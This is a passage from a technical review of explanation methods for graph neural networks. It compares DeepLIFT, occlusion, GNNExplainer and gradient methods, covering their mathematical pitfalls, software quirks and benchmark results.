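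Biases can make the scores differ widely. For y = ReLU(x − 10) at x = 11, the output is 1. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give x a score of 1, whereas Input × Gradient gives it 11, and the bias accounts for the other −10. Many GNN layers have biases by default, and batch normalisation also adds constants, so exact matches are less common in practice. The scores can still be close. Ancona and colleagues found that all the methods were equivalent in a shallow network that classified film reviews, because the network behaved almost like a linear model.

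### Neutral nodes and neutral edges

DeepLIFT's reference input can be the background for an image or the average letter frequencies for DNA, but it is less clear what a neutral node would be. If elements are one-hot encoded, a vector of zeros represents an atom of no element, which never appears in the training data. The average of all atoms in the data is no more realistic, because it is mostly carbon with a little of every other element.

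Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues dealt with this for integrated gradients by training the network to treat the reference as neutral. Their null graph has the same edges as the molecule, but every atom and bond has the type "unspecified". They made null graphs from 20% of the positive molecules, labelled each one positive or negative with equal probability, and added them to the training data. The same reference would work for DeepLIFT. But this training isn't an option when someone else has already trained the model, and the extra data may change what the network learns.

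In the Infection task, the natural reference is "healthy", the neutral state. A feature that equals its reference has a difference of 0, so it always scores 0. The healthy node B, which is on the path from the infected node A to the target D, therefore scores 0 with DeepLIFT, as it did with Input × Gradient.

In BA-Shapes, all nodes have the same features, so an average or shuffled reference equals the input and every score is 0. A reference of zeros gives nonzero scores, but it leaves the edges of the house in place. If the network has biases, part of the house may therefore still affect the output when all features are zero. DeepLIFT only distributes the difference between the actual output and the reference output, so its scores leave out that effect.

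When the label depends on edges, the graph structure needs a reference too. With the edge weights that He, Rafiey and colleagues use, the reference can be a graph with every edge weight set to 0. In the simplified Infection network, the output at D is the product of two edge weights. It is 1 on the actual graph and 0 on the reference, so each edge should presumably get 0.5. Integrated gradients does give 0.5 to each, but multiplying each edge's gradient by its difference from the reference gives 1 to each, and the sum of 2 is twice the actual change in output. The Rescale rule doesn't prevent this, because it covers only steps with a single input.

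### Products in attention layers

Attention layers contain such products even when the edges are fixed, because a GAT multiplies each neighbour's vector by a weight that depends on the features. Suppose a node attends to two neighbours. With all features at zero, the neighbours are identical, so each has a weight of 0.5. On the actual input, one of them has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 1, so its message rises from 0 to 0.8. Ordinary gradients for the product attribute 0.8 to the value and 0.3 to the weight, for a total of 1.1 rather than 0.8.

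Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT loses completeness in this way and gave poor explanations for recurrent language models, which also multiply activations. They recommend avoiding this form of DeepLIFT for such networks. One remedy is to average each factor's contribution over the two orders in which the factors can change. If the weight changes first, it adds nothing, because the value is still 0, and the value then adds 0.8. If the value changes first, it adds 0.5, and the weight then adds 0.3. The averages are 0.65 for the value and 0.15 for the weight, which add up to 0.8.

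### What the software supports

Captum, a widely used library of explainers for PyTorch, now applies this remedy to products and quotients. Its current source code also has rules for matrix products, softmax, maxima and the common activation functions. However, its *DeepLift* documentation explains that it offers only the Rescale rule and uses a reference of zeros unless the user supplies another. The original DeepLIFT code includes RevealCancel, but it is for Keras and TensorFlow, and users of other libraries have to rebuild their models in it. DeepLIFT results for GNNs written in PyTorch therefore probably come from the Rescale rule.

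PyTorch Geometric connects GNNs to Captum but refuses to run DeepLIFT. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.captum_explainer* lists six supported methods, including saliency, Input × Gradient and integrated gradients, and raises an error for any other. In version 2.7.0, Debian's copy of *test_captum_explainer.py* contains a test that requires this error for DeepLIFT. Researchers who want DeepLIFT scores have to call Captum directly or write their own code, and several mistakes can then go unnoticed:

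- **Missing rules.** Captum uses the plain gradient for any operation without a DeepLIFT rule, and gives no warning. This is correct for sums and means over neighbours, which are linear, but can be wrong for maxima computed with scatter operations, a common way to combine neighbours in GNN code. If two neighbours have the values 3 and 2, and 0 and 5 on the reference, their maximum falls by 2. The plain gradient gives the first neighbour a score of 3 and the second 0.
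- **Older versions.** Captum used to apply its rules only to activation functions defined as separate modules. If a model called ReLU as a function, as GNN code often does, the ReLU kept its plain gradient. With a reference of zeros and no other nonlinear steps, the "DeepLIFT" scores were then simply Input × Gradient scores. For Model A, every node would have scored 0.
- **A reference without edges.** Captum puts the reference rows below the input rows and runs the model once on both. For a graph of six nodes, this gives 12 rows. If the model keeps its original list of edges, the last six nodes have none, so the reference activations come from a graph without edges.
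- **Mismatched edges.** Giving the model two separate copies of the graph solves the previous problem. But attention layers often append an edge from each node to itself at the end of the list. The first half of the list then mixes edges from both copies, and Captum compares the wrong edges with each other.

Using the same ReLU module after several layers, another common habit in GNN code, at least causes an error.

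A completeness check can detect many of these mistakes. The scores of all nodes should add up to the difference between the explained output on the actual graph and on the reference graph, each computed in a separate run. Captum's built-in check treats each row as an independent example, which is right for a batch of images but wrong for nodes that exchange messages, so researchers need to compute the sum themselves. Even when the sum is correct, the scores may be divided wrongly among the nodes. In the example with red and blue nodes, the Rescale scores add up to 2, the model's output, even though the three red nodes get zero.

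## GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer changes many parts of the input at once, whereas occlusion, the simplest perturbation method, deletes one part at a time and measures the change in the output.

### Occlusion

The occlusion score of node v is

Occ(v) = y(G) − y(G without v)

where y(G) is the model's output on the full graph. A positive score means that the output falls when v is missing. The same formula works for edges. Occlusion needs no gradients, but it takes one extra run of the model per node.

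Occlusion works well when pieces of evidence have to occur together. If a graph has one red node and one blue node, and the model outputs the smaller of the two counts, deleting either node lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both score 1. But occlusion fails when evidence is redundant. In Model A with two marked nodes, no single deletion changes the output, so all six nodes score 0 and the expected Recall@2 is at chance.

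Deleting nodes in groups would solve this, but a graph of n nodes has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 64 for six nodes and more than 33 million for 25.

Deletion can also change a model's output by making the graph unlike those it was trained on. *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2020) gives an example that uses occlusion on a model that detects cliques, groups of nodes that are all joined to one another. The edge with the highest score was not in a clique. Removing it split the graph in two, and the model had trained only on connected graphs, so the change in output was probably due to the unfamiliar input.

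### From subgraphs to soft masks

Ying and colleagues avoid testing every subset by turning the search into an optimisation problem. They look for a small subgraph G_S with the highest mutual information with the prediction:

MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S), with |G_S| ≤ K

Here Y is the predicted label and K limits the size of the subgraph. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the model gives one class a probability of 1. H(Y) is constant because the trained model doesn't change. Maximising the mutual information therefore means finding the subgraph that makes the model's prediction least uncertain.

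A model can also assign high probability to the wrong class, so in practice Ying and colleagues instead minimise −log P(c | G_S), where c is the predicted class.

That still leaves too many subgraphs to try, so instead of keeping or deleting each edge, GNNExplainer multiplies the message along it by a weight m_e between 0 and 1. One can interpret m_e as the probability that a randomly drawn subgraph contains the edge. Averaging the loss over many such subgraphs would be slow, so GNNExplainer runs the model once, on the weighted graph. This shortcut is mathematically justified only if the loss is convex in the weights. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true of neural networks, but found that the method often gave good explanations anyway.

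The two can differ in Model A. If nodes 1 and 2 each have a weight of 0.5, then s = 1 on the weighted graph and the output is 1. But if each node is instead present with probability 0.5, both are missing a quarter of the time, and the output is then 0.

Most implementations add two penalties, which gives the loss

L = −log P(c | weighted graph) + α Σ m_e + (β/n) Σ h(m_e)

h(m) = −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m)

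where n is the number of weights. The first penalty grows with the size of the explanation. The second is the entropy of the weights. It is highest at m = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each weight towards a clear yes or no. Common settings are α = 0.005 and β = 1.

The optimisation works as follows:

1. Draw a random number M_e for each edge and set m_e = 1/(1 + exp(−M_e)), which is 0.5 on average.
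2. Run the model on the weighted graph and compute L.
3. Compute the gradient of L with respect to every M_e, keeping the model's own parameters fixed.
4. Change every M_e slightly in the direction that lowers L.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Ying and colleagues used 100 to 300 rounds.

Ying and colleagues turn the final weights into a subgraph by applying the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of the desired size. In graph classification, they then keep only the largest connected component. This suits tasks with a single motif, but it can discard a relevant chemical group when a label depends on two separate ones. Computing Recall@k directly from the weights avoids this problem.

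### Edge, node and feature masks

The original GNNExplainer learns an edge mask and a feature mask. The feature mask has one weight per feature, shared by all nodes, so it can't rank nodes. Multiplying a feature by zero would have little effect if its value were already close to zero, even if that value mattered. Ying and colleagues therefore replace the feature's value x with z + F·(x − z), where F is the feature's weight and z is a value drawn at random from the data. As F falls from 1 to 0, the result moves from x to z.

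An edge mask has to be converted into node scores, like any other set of edge scores. GNN software usually stores an undirected edge as two directed ones, each with its own weight. Xu, Tao and Tan first add the two weights.

In the simplified Infection network, the output at D is the product of the weights on A → B and B → D, so the optimisation raises both if the gain outweighs the size penalty. The other edges do not affect the output, so the size penalty lowers their weights. If each node is scored by the highest weight among its edges, A, B and D score high and C, E and F score low. Recall@3 is therefore 1, compared with an expected 0.6 for Input × Gradient.

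A node mask has one weight per node, which usually multiplies the node's input features. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use only this kind of mask. The nodes in their graphs are steps in a language model's written reasoning, and a GNN predicts whether the final answer is correct. Each step's score is its weight divided by the graph's average weight. The division is meant to make scores comparable across graphs, and it doesn't change the ranking within a graph.

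Node masks need no conversion, but like Input × Gradient, they can miss nodes whose features are 0. If "healthy" is coded as 0, multiplying B's feature by any weight leaves it at 0, so keeping B does not improve the prediction during optimisation. A study's recall for GNNExplainer can therefore depend on which kind of mask it used.

The choice of mask can also affect the other explainers in a comparison. Xu, Tao and Tan found that GNNExplainer leaves its edge masks attached to the model when it finishes, which blocks the gradients that other explainers need, so they gave each explainer a fresh copy of the model.

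### One sufficient node out of two

The edges in Model A have no effect, so explaining it requires a node mask. The four unmarked nodes contribute nothing, which leaves s = m_1 + m_2. Treat the output y as the probability of "yes". Whenever m_1 + m_2 is at least 1, the output is 1 and the first term of the loss is 0. The size penalty favours reducing the total to exactly 1, but it doesn't determine how to divide that total between the nodes:

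| m_1 | m_2 | Output | Size | Entropy, h(m_1) + h(m_2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The entropy penalty favours the last row, in which only one marked node, node 1, remains. By symmetry, it could equally be node 2. If an unmarked node ranks second, Recall@2 is 0.5. If the other five nodes tie at 0, node 2 has a one-in-five chance of ranking second, and the expected Recall@2 is 0.6. In the first three rows, both marked nodes rank above the rest and Recall@2 is 1, so the entropy penalty lowers recall in this case.

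More redundancy makes recall worse. If five of 25 nodes have marks and GNNExplainer keeps only one of them, the expected Recall@5 is 0.33, compared with 0.2 for a random ranking.

The optimisation may have succeeded despite this low recall, because GNNExplainer looks for a small set of nodes that is sufficient for the prediction, whereas Recall@k measures how much of the full set of reasoning nodes it found. If there are two reasoning nodes and either is sufficient, marking one fully explains the prediction but gives a recall of only 50%. This conflict disappears if any sufficient copy counts as correct, as Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues allow for repeated chemical groups.

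The two standards are also closer when the prediction requires most of the evidence. In the earlier graph with three red, two blue and five gray nodes, the model outputs the smaller of the two colour counts, which is 2. Two red nodes and both blue ones are enough to preserve that output. If GNNExplainer keeps only those four nodes, its expected Recall@5 is 0.83, compared with 0.625 for DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule.

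### When GNNExplainer reduces to the sign of the gradient

Ying and colleagues argued that gradient methods are unsuitable for graphs because the gradient for an edge can be very large over only a small range of weights. But GNNExplainer also uses gradients to adjust its weights. He, Rafiey and colleagues worked out when GNNExplainer's result depends only on the signs of those gradients.

In a binary classification task, let z be the logit of the predicted class. If z increases with an edge's weight m_e over the whole range from 0 to 1, the probability of that class is highest at m_e = 1. If z decreases throughout, the probability is highest at m_e = 0, so only the sign of the gradient determines the best weight. Ignoring the penalties, an edge with a gradient of 5 and one with a gradient of 0.1 both end up with a weight of 1, and the scores no longer show which has the stronger effect. If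 there are more than k such edges, small leftover differences between their weights determine which ones make the top k.

For a GNN with one linear layer, He, Rafiey and colleagues prove that the best subgraph contains exactly the neighbours with a positive Input × Gradient score. The subgraph therefore leaves out nodes that count against the prediction, as well as irrelevant ones.

They tested this on the Saturation task with red and blue neighbours, which they call Negative Evidence. They compared GNNExplainer's weights with those from a simple rule, Positive Gradients, which gives an edge a 1 if its gradient exceeds a small threshold and a 0 otherwise. The average cosine similarity was 0.998, both in this task and in a version with three colours, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores were in the same proportions.

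This limits recall when the list of reasoning nodes includes evidence on both sides. For a node with three red neighbours, one blue and six gray, GNNExplainer keeps the red ones and gives the other seven scores near 0. If those seven tie, the expected Recall@4 is 0.79.

When He, Rafiey and colleagues used GNNExplainer to explain the opposite class, it kept the evidence against the original prediction, which the first explanation had left out. They subtracted the second set of weights from the first, and the result had a cosine similarity of 0.974 with the plain edge gradients. In this task, running two full optimisations gave approximately the same information as the gradients, which need only a single backward pass.

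The match was weaker in more complex models. For a four-layer network on Infection, the cosine similarity between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients was 0.847. That number is hard to interpret without a baseline, because non-negative scores tend to have high similarity. Random weights between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of about 0.61 with Positive Gradients if half of the edges had positive gradients, and about 0.87 if all did.

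He, Rafiey and colleagues also trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to five layers on eight real datasets, and varied each edge's weight from 1 to 0 to see whether its gradient changed sign. Only a small percentage of gradients changed sign in node classification, but nearly all did in graph classification, so the condition behind the result rarely held there. GNNExplainer's scores still resembled Positive Gradients, which the researchers attribute partly to the penalties.

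The analysis considers one edge at a time, so it doesn't cover redundant evidence. In Model A with node 2 fully present, the gradient for node 1's weight is zero over the whole range and has no sign to show whether the weight will rise or fall. Node 1's weight then depends on the penalties and on node 2's weight, which changes at the same time.

### Graphs unlike the training data

Soft masks produce graphs unlike those the model was trained on. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer raise the same objection to GNNExplainer as to occlusion, since a mask that removes edges can also break a graph apart. Soft masks also give edges partial weights, while most GNNs train on graphs in which an edge is either present or absent.

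In *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) measured how edge weights affect a GCN's accuracy on BA-2Motifs. They trained the GCN on ordinary graphs, then gave the motif edges one weight and the base edges another. Accuracy stayed high only when both weights were close to 1. In one example, the GCN misclassified a graph with weights of 0.9 on the motif and 0.3 on the base. A good explanation would have similar weights, but the first term of GNNExplainer's loss would penalise it heavily. The size penalty makes the problem worse by pushing most weights towards zero, far from the training data.

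Chen and colleagues propose training a second model on both ordinary and weighted graphs, then explaining that model instead. Its explanations apply to the original model only if the two models rely on the same evidence. They prove that this holds when both models are nearly optimal and, among other conditions, each input has only one valid explanation, which is not the case when the evidence is redundant.

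Partial weights can also create evidence that was not in the input. Suppose gray nodes have the value 0, blue nodes 1 and red nodes 2, and the model outputs yes if any node has a value close to 1. A graph has one blue node, one red node and four gray ones. Keeping only the blue node preserves the output, and this explanation has size 1. Keeping only the red node with a weight of 0.5 turns its value into 1, which also preserves the output, but this explanation has size 0.5. If size is the only penalty, GNNExplainer's best explanation is therefore the red node, although the model output yes because of the blue one, and Recall@1 is 0.

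The entropy penalty prevents this. With α = 0.005 and β = 1, halving the size lowers the size term by 0.0025, while a weight of 0.5 adds 0.116 to the entropy term. The penalty protects against artificial evidence here but removes one of two redundant nodes in Model A, so turning it off would reduce recall here and improve it in Model A.

### Penalty weights and random seeds

The size penalty can hide redundant evidence even without help from the entropy penalty. Suppose a node has ten red neighbours, each of which adds 1 to the logit for red. As the weights increase, the probability approaches 1 and each further increase gains less. The optimum is where the gain equals α, which gives

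Σ m_e = log((1 − α)/α)

The ten weights add up to 6.9 with α = 0.001, 5.3 with α = 0.005 and 2.9 with α = 0.05. If the weights end up near 0 or 1, GNNExplainer keeps about seven, five or three of the ten neighbours depending on α, which has nothing to do with the model.

The entropy penalty makes the starting weights matter. He, Rafiey and colleagues show that it has no effect at exactly 0.5 and then accelerates a weight in whichever direction it first moves. For an edge that has no influence on the prediction, the two penalties compete, and the weight increases if

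log(m_e/(1 − m_e)) > αn/β

With α = 0.005, β = 1 and n = 20 edges, the tipping point is m_e = 0.525. An irrelevant edge that started at 0.55 would end up near 1, unless the software removes such edges beforehand. With 1,000 edges, the tipping point is 0.993, so the size penalty would push almost any irrelevant edge toward 0. The same settings can therefore work well on large graphs and badly on small ones.

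*GNNX-BENCH* measured the effect of the random seed by running explainers three times on the same trained GNN and keeping ten edges each time. GNNExplainer was the least stable, with a Jaccard similarity of around 0.5 between runs, which means that two lists of ten edges share six or seven.

Symmetry explains little of this variation. GNNExplainer can score two interchangeable groups differently, but when Xu, Tao and Tan compared runs that selected different subgraphs, only 0.4% of the pairs differed by swapping symmetric parts. Unnecessary edges are another possible cause. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2025) found that weak size limits let unnecessary parts into explanations, which then varied with the training seed. But it studied models that produce their own explanations, so the result may not apply to GNNExplainer.

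Averaging over seeds can help when the variation comes from redundant evidence. If each run on Model A keeps either node 1 or node 2 with equal probability and scores all other nodes 0, both marked nodes rank at the top once each has been kept. The chance of this is 50% after two runs and 94% after five.

### Stability on random graphs

In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) tested whether GNNExplainer gives consistent results for models that solve the same task perfectly. The models had to distinguish BA graphs from Erdős–Rényi (ER) graphs, in which edges join random pairs of nodes. Each graph had 300 nodes and about three edges per node. No motif determines the label, so the study examined the feature mask rather than reasoning nodes.

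Every node had four features: its degree, the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (the share of possible connections between its neighbours that exist) and its core number. A node's core number is the largest k for which it belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least k neighbours. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to four layers, all of which reached 100% accuracy. They expected degree to be the most important feature, because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions.

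GNNExplainer mostly did not confirm this. In the GCNs, neighbour degree and core number were the most important features for ER graphs, except in the two-layer model. In the GATs, degree was also no more important than these two for ER graphs. Scores varied most from graph to graph in the GINs, possibly because GINs are more sensitive to differences in structure. Only the clustering coefficient had consistently low importance in all three architectures.

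However, the surprising ranking is only weak evidence against GNNExplainer. The two kinds of graph have the same average degree, and the models average over all nodes before classifying a graph. The average neighbour degree is higher in BA graphs because they have a few highly connected nodes. Core number is even more informative. If each new node in a BA graph adds three edges, almost every node has a core number of exactly 3, while core numbers in ER graphs vary. A model could reach perfect accuracy with either feature, and a faithful explainer would then rank that feature above degree.

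The importance of features also differed between architectures on a harder task. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov took four real networks, including one of US airports, and rewired them at random in three ways. The first preserved only the numbers of nodes and edges, the second also preserved every node's degree, and the third also preserved which degrees tend to be connected. The models had to identify the type of rewiring, and again they all reached 100% accuracy. For airport networks rewired in the third way, the clustering coefficient had some importance in the GCNs and GATs but almost none in the GINs.

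Different architectures may well solve a task in different ways, so these disagreements don't show that any of the explanations is wrong. The effect of the random seed is more troubling, because changing it altered the importance of the features, sometimes drastically, without affecting accuracy. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov point out that the retrained model may rely on other features, or GNNExplainer may settle on a different solution. Their experiment can't separate these two causes, but the repeated runs in *GNNX-BENCH* show that GNNExplainer's results can change even when the model stays the same.

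## What the comparisons found

None of the main comparisons includes all four explainers. Most include saliency and GNNExplainer, few include Input × Gradient, and almost none include DeepLIFT. No explainer did best on every task. GNNExplainer beat saliency on the early motif tasks, but saliency was better at finding a single decisive node and at locating the relevant atoms in molecules.

### Tests before 2025

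Early results favoured GNNExplainer. In *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?*, Sun, Valente and colleagues (2021) checked whether motif edges scored higher than other edges in three motif tasks from Ying and colleagues. GNNExplainer had a higher AUROC than plain gradients on BA-Shapes (0.925 vs. 0.882), Tree-Cycles (0.948 vs. 0.905) and Tree-Grid (0.875 vs. 0.667).

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tested Input × Gradient, but not saliency, DeepLIFT or GNNExplainer. Integrated gradients and class activation mapping (CAM) had the highest AUROC. CAM calculates each node's direct contribution to the output by multiplying the node's final vector by the output layer's weights. The researchers also trained networks on increasingly scrambled labels. For a GCN on the benzene task, CAM's AUROC fell along with the network's accuracy, but Input × Gradient's AUROC did not track accuracy. This counts against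 Input × Gradient, because a network that has learned less about benzene should give worse explanations.

Faber and colleagues tested several gradient methods, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer on the Infection, Community and Saturation tasks. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, PGM-Explainer did poorly, and no explainer did well on all three.

Agarwal and colleagues compared eight explainers on SG-Base, where the reasoning nodes are the house nodes near the target. They marked the top 25% of nodes and measured the Jaccard similarity with the ground truth:

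| Explainer | GIN | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.193 | 0.194 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.103 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.383 |
| Random nodes | 0.148 | 0.075 |

SubgraphX, which searches connected subgraphs, was clearly the best. The comparison between GNNExplainer and chance is less clear, because GNNExplainer scored below random for the GIN and above it for the GCN. A random choice of nodes does not depend on the model, so the two random scores should have been about equal.

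Agarwal and colleagues also concluded that explainers fail when many nodes are relevant. They measured unfaithfulness rather than recall, by keeping only the marked parts of the input and checking how far the prediction moved. Unfaithfulness was about 60% lower when the motifs were triangles than when they were houses.

The 25% cut-off may account for some of this difference. Triangle nodes make up about 25% of the graph with triangles, so marking a quarter of the nodes can cover nearly all of them. House nodes make up about 46% of SG-Base, so even a perfect explainer would miss almost half of them at this cut-off, which caps its Jaccard similarity at about 0.55.

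### Baselines that ignore the model

Random nodes are an easy baseline to beat. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) included a harder one, personalised PageRank, which uses the graph but not the model. It follows a random walk that starts at the node being classified, moves along edges and sometimes jumps back to the start. A node's score is the share of time the walk spends at that node. The scores would be the same for a perfect network and an untrained one, yet PageRank did best on the synthetic benchmarks.

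PageRank does well because these benchmarks place the relevant nodes close to the target. In a house attached to the base graph by one of its bottom nodes, with no extra noise edges, the top node is one step from the two middle nodes, two steps from the two bottom nodes and three steps from the nearest base node. If the top node is the target, ranking nodes by distance alone gives a Recall@5 of 1.

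Distance is less useful in Infection, but it still helps. In the earlier eight-node example, the reasoning nodes for D are A, B and D. A PageRank walker that goes backwards along the edges from D spends the most time at D, then equal time at B, C and E, and less at A and F. This gives an expected Recall@3 of 0.56. In the simplified two-layer network, saliency reached 0.33 and Input × Gradient 0.6, so PageRank beats saliency and nearly matches Input × Gradient without using any information about who is infected.

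GNNExplainer's AUROC of 0.925 on BA-Shapes is therefore weak evidence that it can explain a model. PageRank was less successful on tasks with more complex graphs, where Amara and colleagues found that gradient methods did better.

As another check, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues ran the explainers on an untrained network for their molecule tasks. The explanations were no better than chance on average, so the high scores on those tasks depended on what the trained networks had learned.

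### Four signal shapes

Higgins and colleagues asked in 2026 whether the best explainer depends on how the signal is arranged. They built small graphs with one feature per node and planted signals of four shapes:

- a single node in a graph of 8
- a hub and its direct neighbours in a graph of 10
- a pathway of five connected nodes in a graph of 12
- a cascade, a chain of five nodes along which the signal grows, also in a graph of 12

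They generated 300 graphs for each shape and trained a three-layer GNN, which classified every test graph correctly. They then used saliency, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and ε-LRP to explain 20 held-out graphs per shape, but did not test Input × Gradient or DeepLIFT. The ε-LRP results were mostly close to those of integrated gradients.

The first table gives the share of graphs in which the highest-scored node belonged to the signal:

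| Shape | Saliency | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single node | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Hub | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Pathway | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Cascade | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

The second gives the attribution mass on the signal nodes, using absolute scores:

| Shape | Saliency | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | Equal scores |
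|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single node | 0.274 | 0.649 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| Hub | 0.772 | 0.930 | 0.676 | – |
| Pathway | 0.461 | 0.727 | 0.495 | 0.417 |
| Cascade | 0.496 | 0.776 | 0.482 | 0.417 |

The last column of each table is calculated from the sizes of the graph and the signal. For hubs, it would depend on the number of neighbours.

With a single signal node, the measure in the first table is the same as Recall@1. Saliency was right in all 20 graphs, GNNExplainer in 18 and integrated gradients in 14. The two-graph gap between saliency and GNNExplainer could easily be chance, but a six-graph gap like the one between saliency and integrated gradients would occur only about 3% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

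On pathways, saliency did much worse. It put 0.461 of its score on the five true nodes, barely more than the 0.417 they would get if all 12 nodes were scored equally. Higgins and colleagues conclude that saliency suits single decisive nodes, while integrated gradients is better when the signal is spread over many nodes.

However, a network may be able to solve the pathway task without locating the pathway. The five signal nodes rise or fall together, so a network could get the right answer by adding up the features of all 12 nodes. Every node would then have the same gradient, and saliency would put 5/12 (0.417) of its score on the pathway.

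A method that multiplies the gradient by the feature would do better on the same network, because the signal nodes have larger values. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, so its average size is about 0.24. If the signal averages 1, as the weights in the cascade task do, the five signal nodes would receive

5 / (5 + 7 × 0.24) = 0.75

of the total score. This is close to the 0.727 and 0.776 that integrated gradients achieved on pathways and cascades.

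If the networks did work this way, saliency's nearly even scores were faithful to them. Ranking nodes by the size of their features, without using the model, would also have found most of the signal, but the study has no such baseline. Testing Input × Gradient would also have helped separate the effect of multiplying by the feature from that of averaging the gradient.

The node that GNNExplainer scored highest was always in the pathway, but pathway nodes received only half of its total score. Higgins and colleagues suggest that it finds a subset of nodes that preserves the prediction, rather than finding the whole pathway.

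The scale of the scores could also explain this. GNNExplainer's weights start at about 0.5, and the study ran the optimisation for only 100 rounds. Suppose every signal node ended at 0.7 and every other node stayed at 0.5. The signal nodes' share of the total score would then be 0.5 on pathways and 0.167 on the single-node task, almost exactly the reported values. But the ranking would be perfect, with a Recall@5 of 1 on pathways.

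A random ranking would have a top-five hit rate almost as high as GNNExplainer's perfect one, so the hit rate can't show which of the two explanations is right. Recall@5 would have distinguished between them.

The trained network can affect the results as much as the explainer. In a second experiment, Higgins and colleagues compared versions of LRP. Their network for the single-node task was right only 80% of the time, and ε-LRP ranked the signal node first in 27% of graphs, compared with 70% in the main experiment.

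### Molecules with and without relevant atoms

Proszewska and colleagues tested saliency, Input × Gradient and GNNExplainer on the same networks, using their seven molecule tasks. These are the average results for atoms in a GIN:

| Explainer | AUROC where some atoms matter | Pass rate where none stands out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
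| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Same score for every atom | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The last row is a calculation, not a result from the study. The pass rate is the share of null explanations whose attribution scores contain no outliers.

Saliency was the best of the four at finding relevant atoms. GNNExplainer was only slightly better than chance, but it was less likely to single out atoms in molecules where none should stand out. Proszewska and colleagues found that, across the explainers they tested, those that located patterns well also tended to highlight something when the pattern was absent.

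The average of the two measures is misleading. Giving every atom the same score would produce an average of 0.75, higher than any explainer achieved on any network in the study. Random scores between 0 and 1 would do about as well, since they rarely contain outliers by this test. GNNExplainer's higher pass rate is therefore not good evidence that it can tell when there is nothing to find, because an explainer that never finds anything would also pass.

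The gap between saliency and Input × Gradient is also uncertain, because the standard deviations were 0.17 and 0.25 and there were only seven tasks. One possible cause of the gap is that ranking by signed Input × Gradient scores puts relevant atoms last if they count against the prediction, which cannot happen with saliency.

Every explainer did best on the three tasks that depend on a single kind of atom (boron, phosphorus or halogen). The hardest tasks were counting rings and detecting rings of more than six atoms. Some explainers also highlighted atoms next to the relevant ones. Proszewska and colleagues attribute this to message passing, which spreads information among neighbours.

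Ring counting is the more informative of the two ring tasks for judging the explainers. The GIN had clearly learned it, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.996, so the poor explanations are harder to blame on the network.

The GIN's F1 score for large rings was 0.930, but about 94.5% of the molecules have no large ring. If the score is an average over both classes, weighted by their size, a network that predicted no large ring for every molecule would score about 0.918. Three other networks in the study scored 0.916, so they may have done this. The GIN may have learned little more, which would leave little for an explainer to find.

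### Why the rankings differ

The studies sometimes disagree even on similar tasks. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues found integrated gradients to be one of the two most accurate methods across tasks that included detecting benzene. When Agarwal and colleagues explained networks that detect benzene rings, integrated gradients had a Jaccard similarity of 0.044, lower than the 0.108 for random atoms.

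The cut-off also applied to the random atoms, so it cannot explain why integrated gradients scored below random. The reference input might explain the low score. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues had trained their networks to treat the reference as neutral, which makes differences from it more meaningful. Agarwal and colleagues also found that integrated gradients had the lowest unfaithfulness of all the methods on this task, so it may have identified atoms that the network used but were not on the list.

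The choice of measure can reverse a ranking even when the network and the explanations stay the same. Higgins and colleagues trained a network to distinguish breast cancer from normal tissue, using gene activity on a network of interacting proteins. They then checked how highly each explainer scored four known cancer genes and their direct neighbours. For the gene MYC, this group has 2,024 members:

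| Explainer | Members in the top 50 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 24 | 0.26 |
| Saliency | 9 | 0.56 |
| GNNExplainer | 9 | 0.35 |
| Chance | 5.3 | 0.50 |

Integrated gradients was the best by the first measure and the worst by the second because it ranked a few members of the group very high and most of the others below genes from outside the group. The results for the other three genes followed a similar pattern. Someone who plans to test 50 genes in the laboratory would prefer integrated gradients, although this group is only a stand-in for the genes that matter.

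Higgins and colleagues ranked genes by how strongly attribution concentrated around them. With integrated gradients, this ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the number of neighbours each gene has. Well-known cancer genes tend to have many neighbours, so here too a simpler baseline, counting neighbours, could rank them highly. When the researchers corrected for the number of neighbours, BRCA1 fell from 900th to 2,037th place, while MYC fell only from 27th to 51st.

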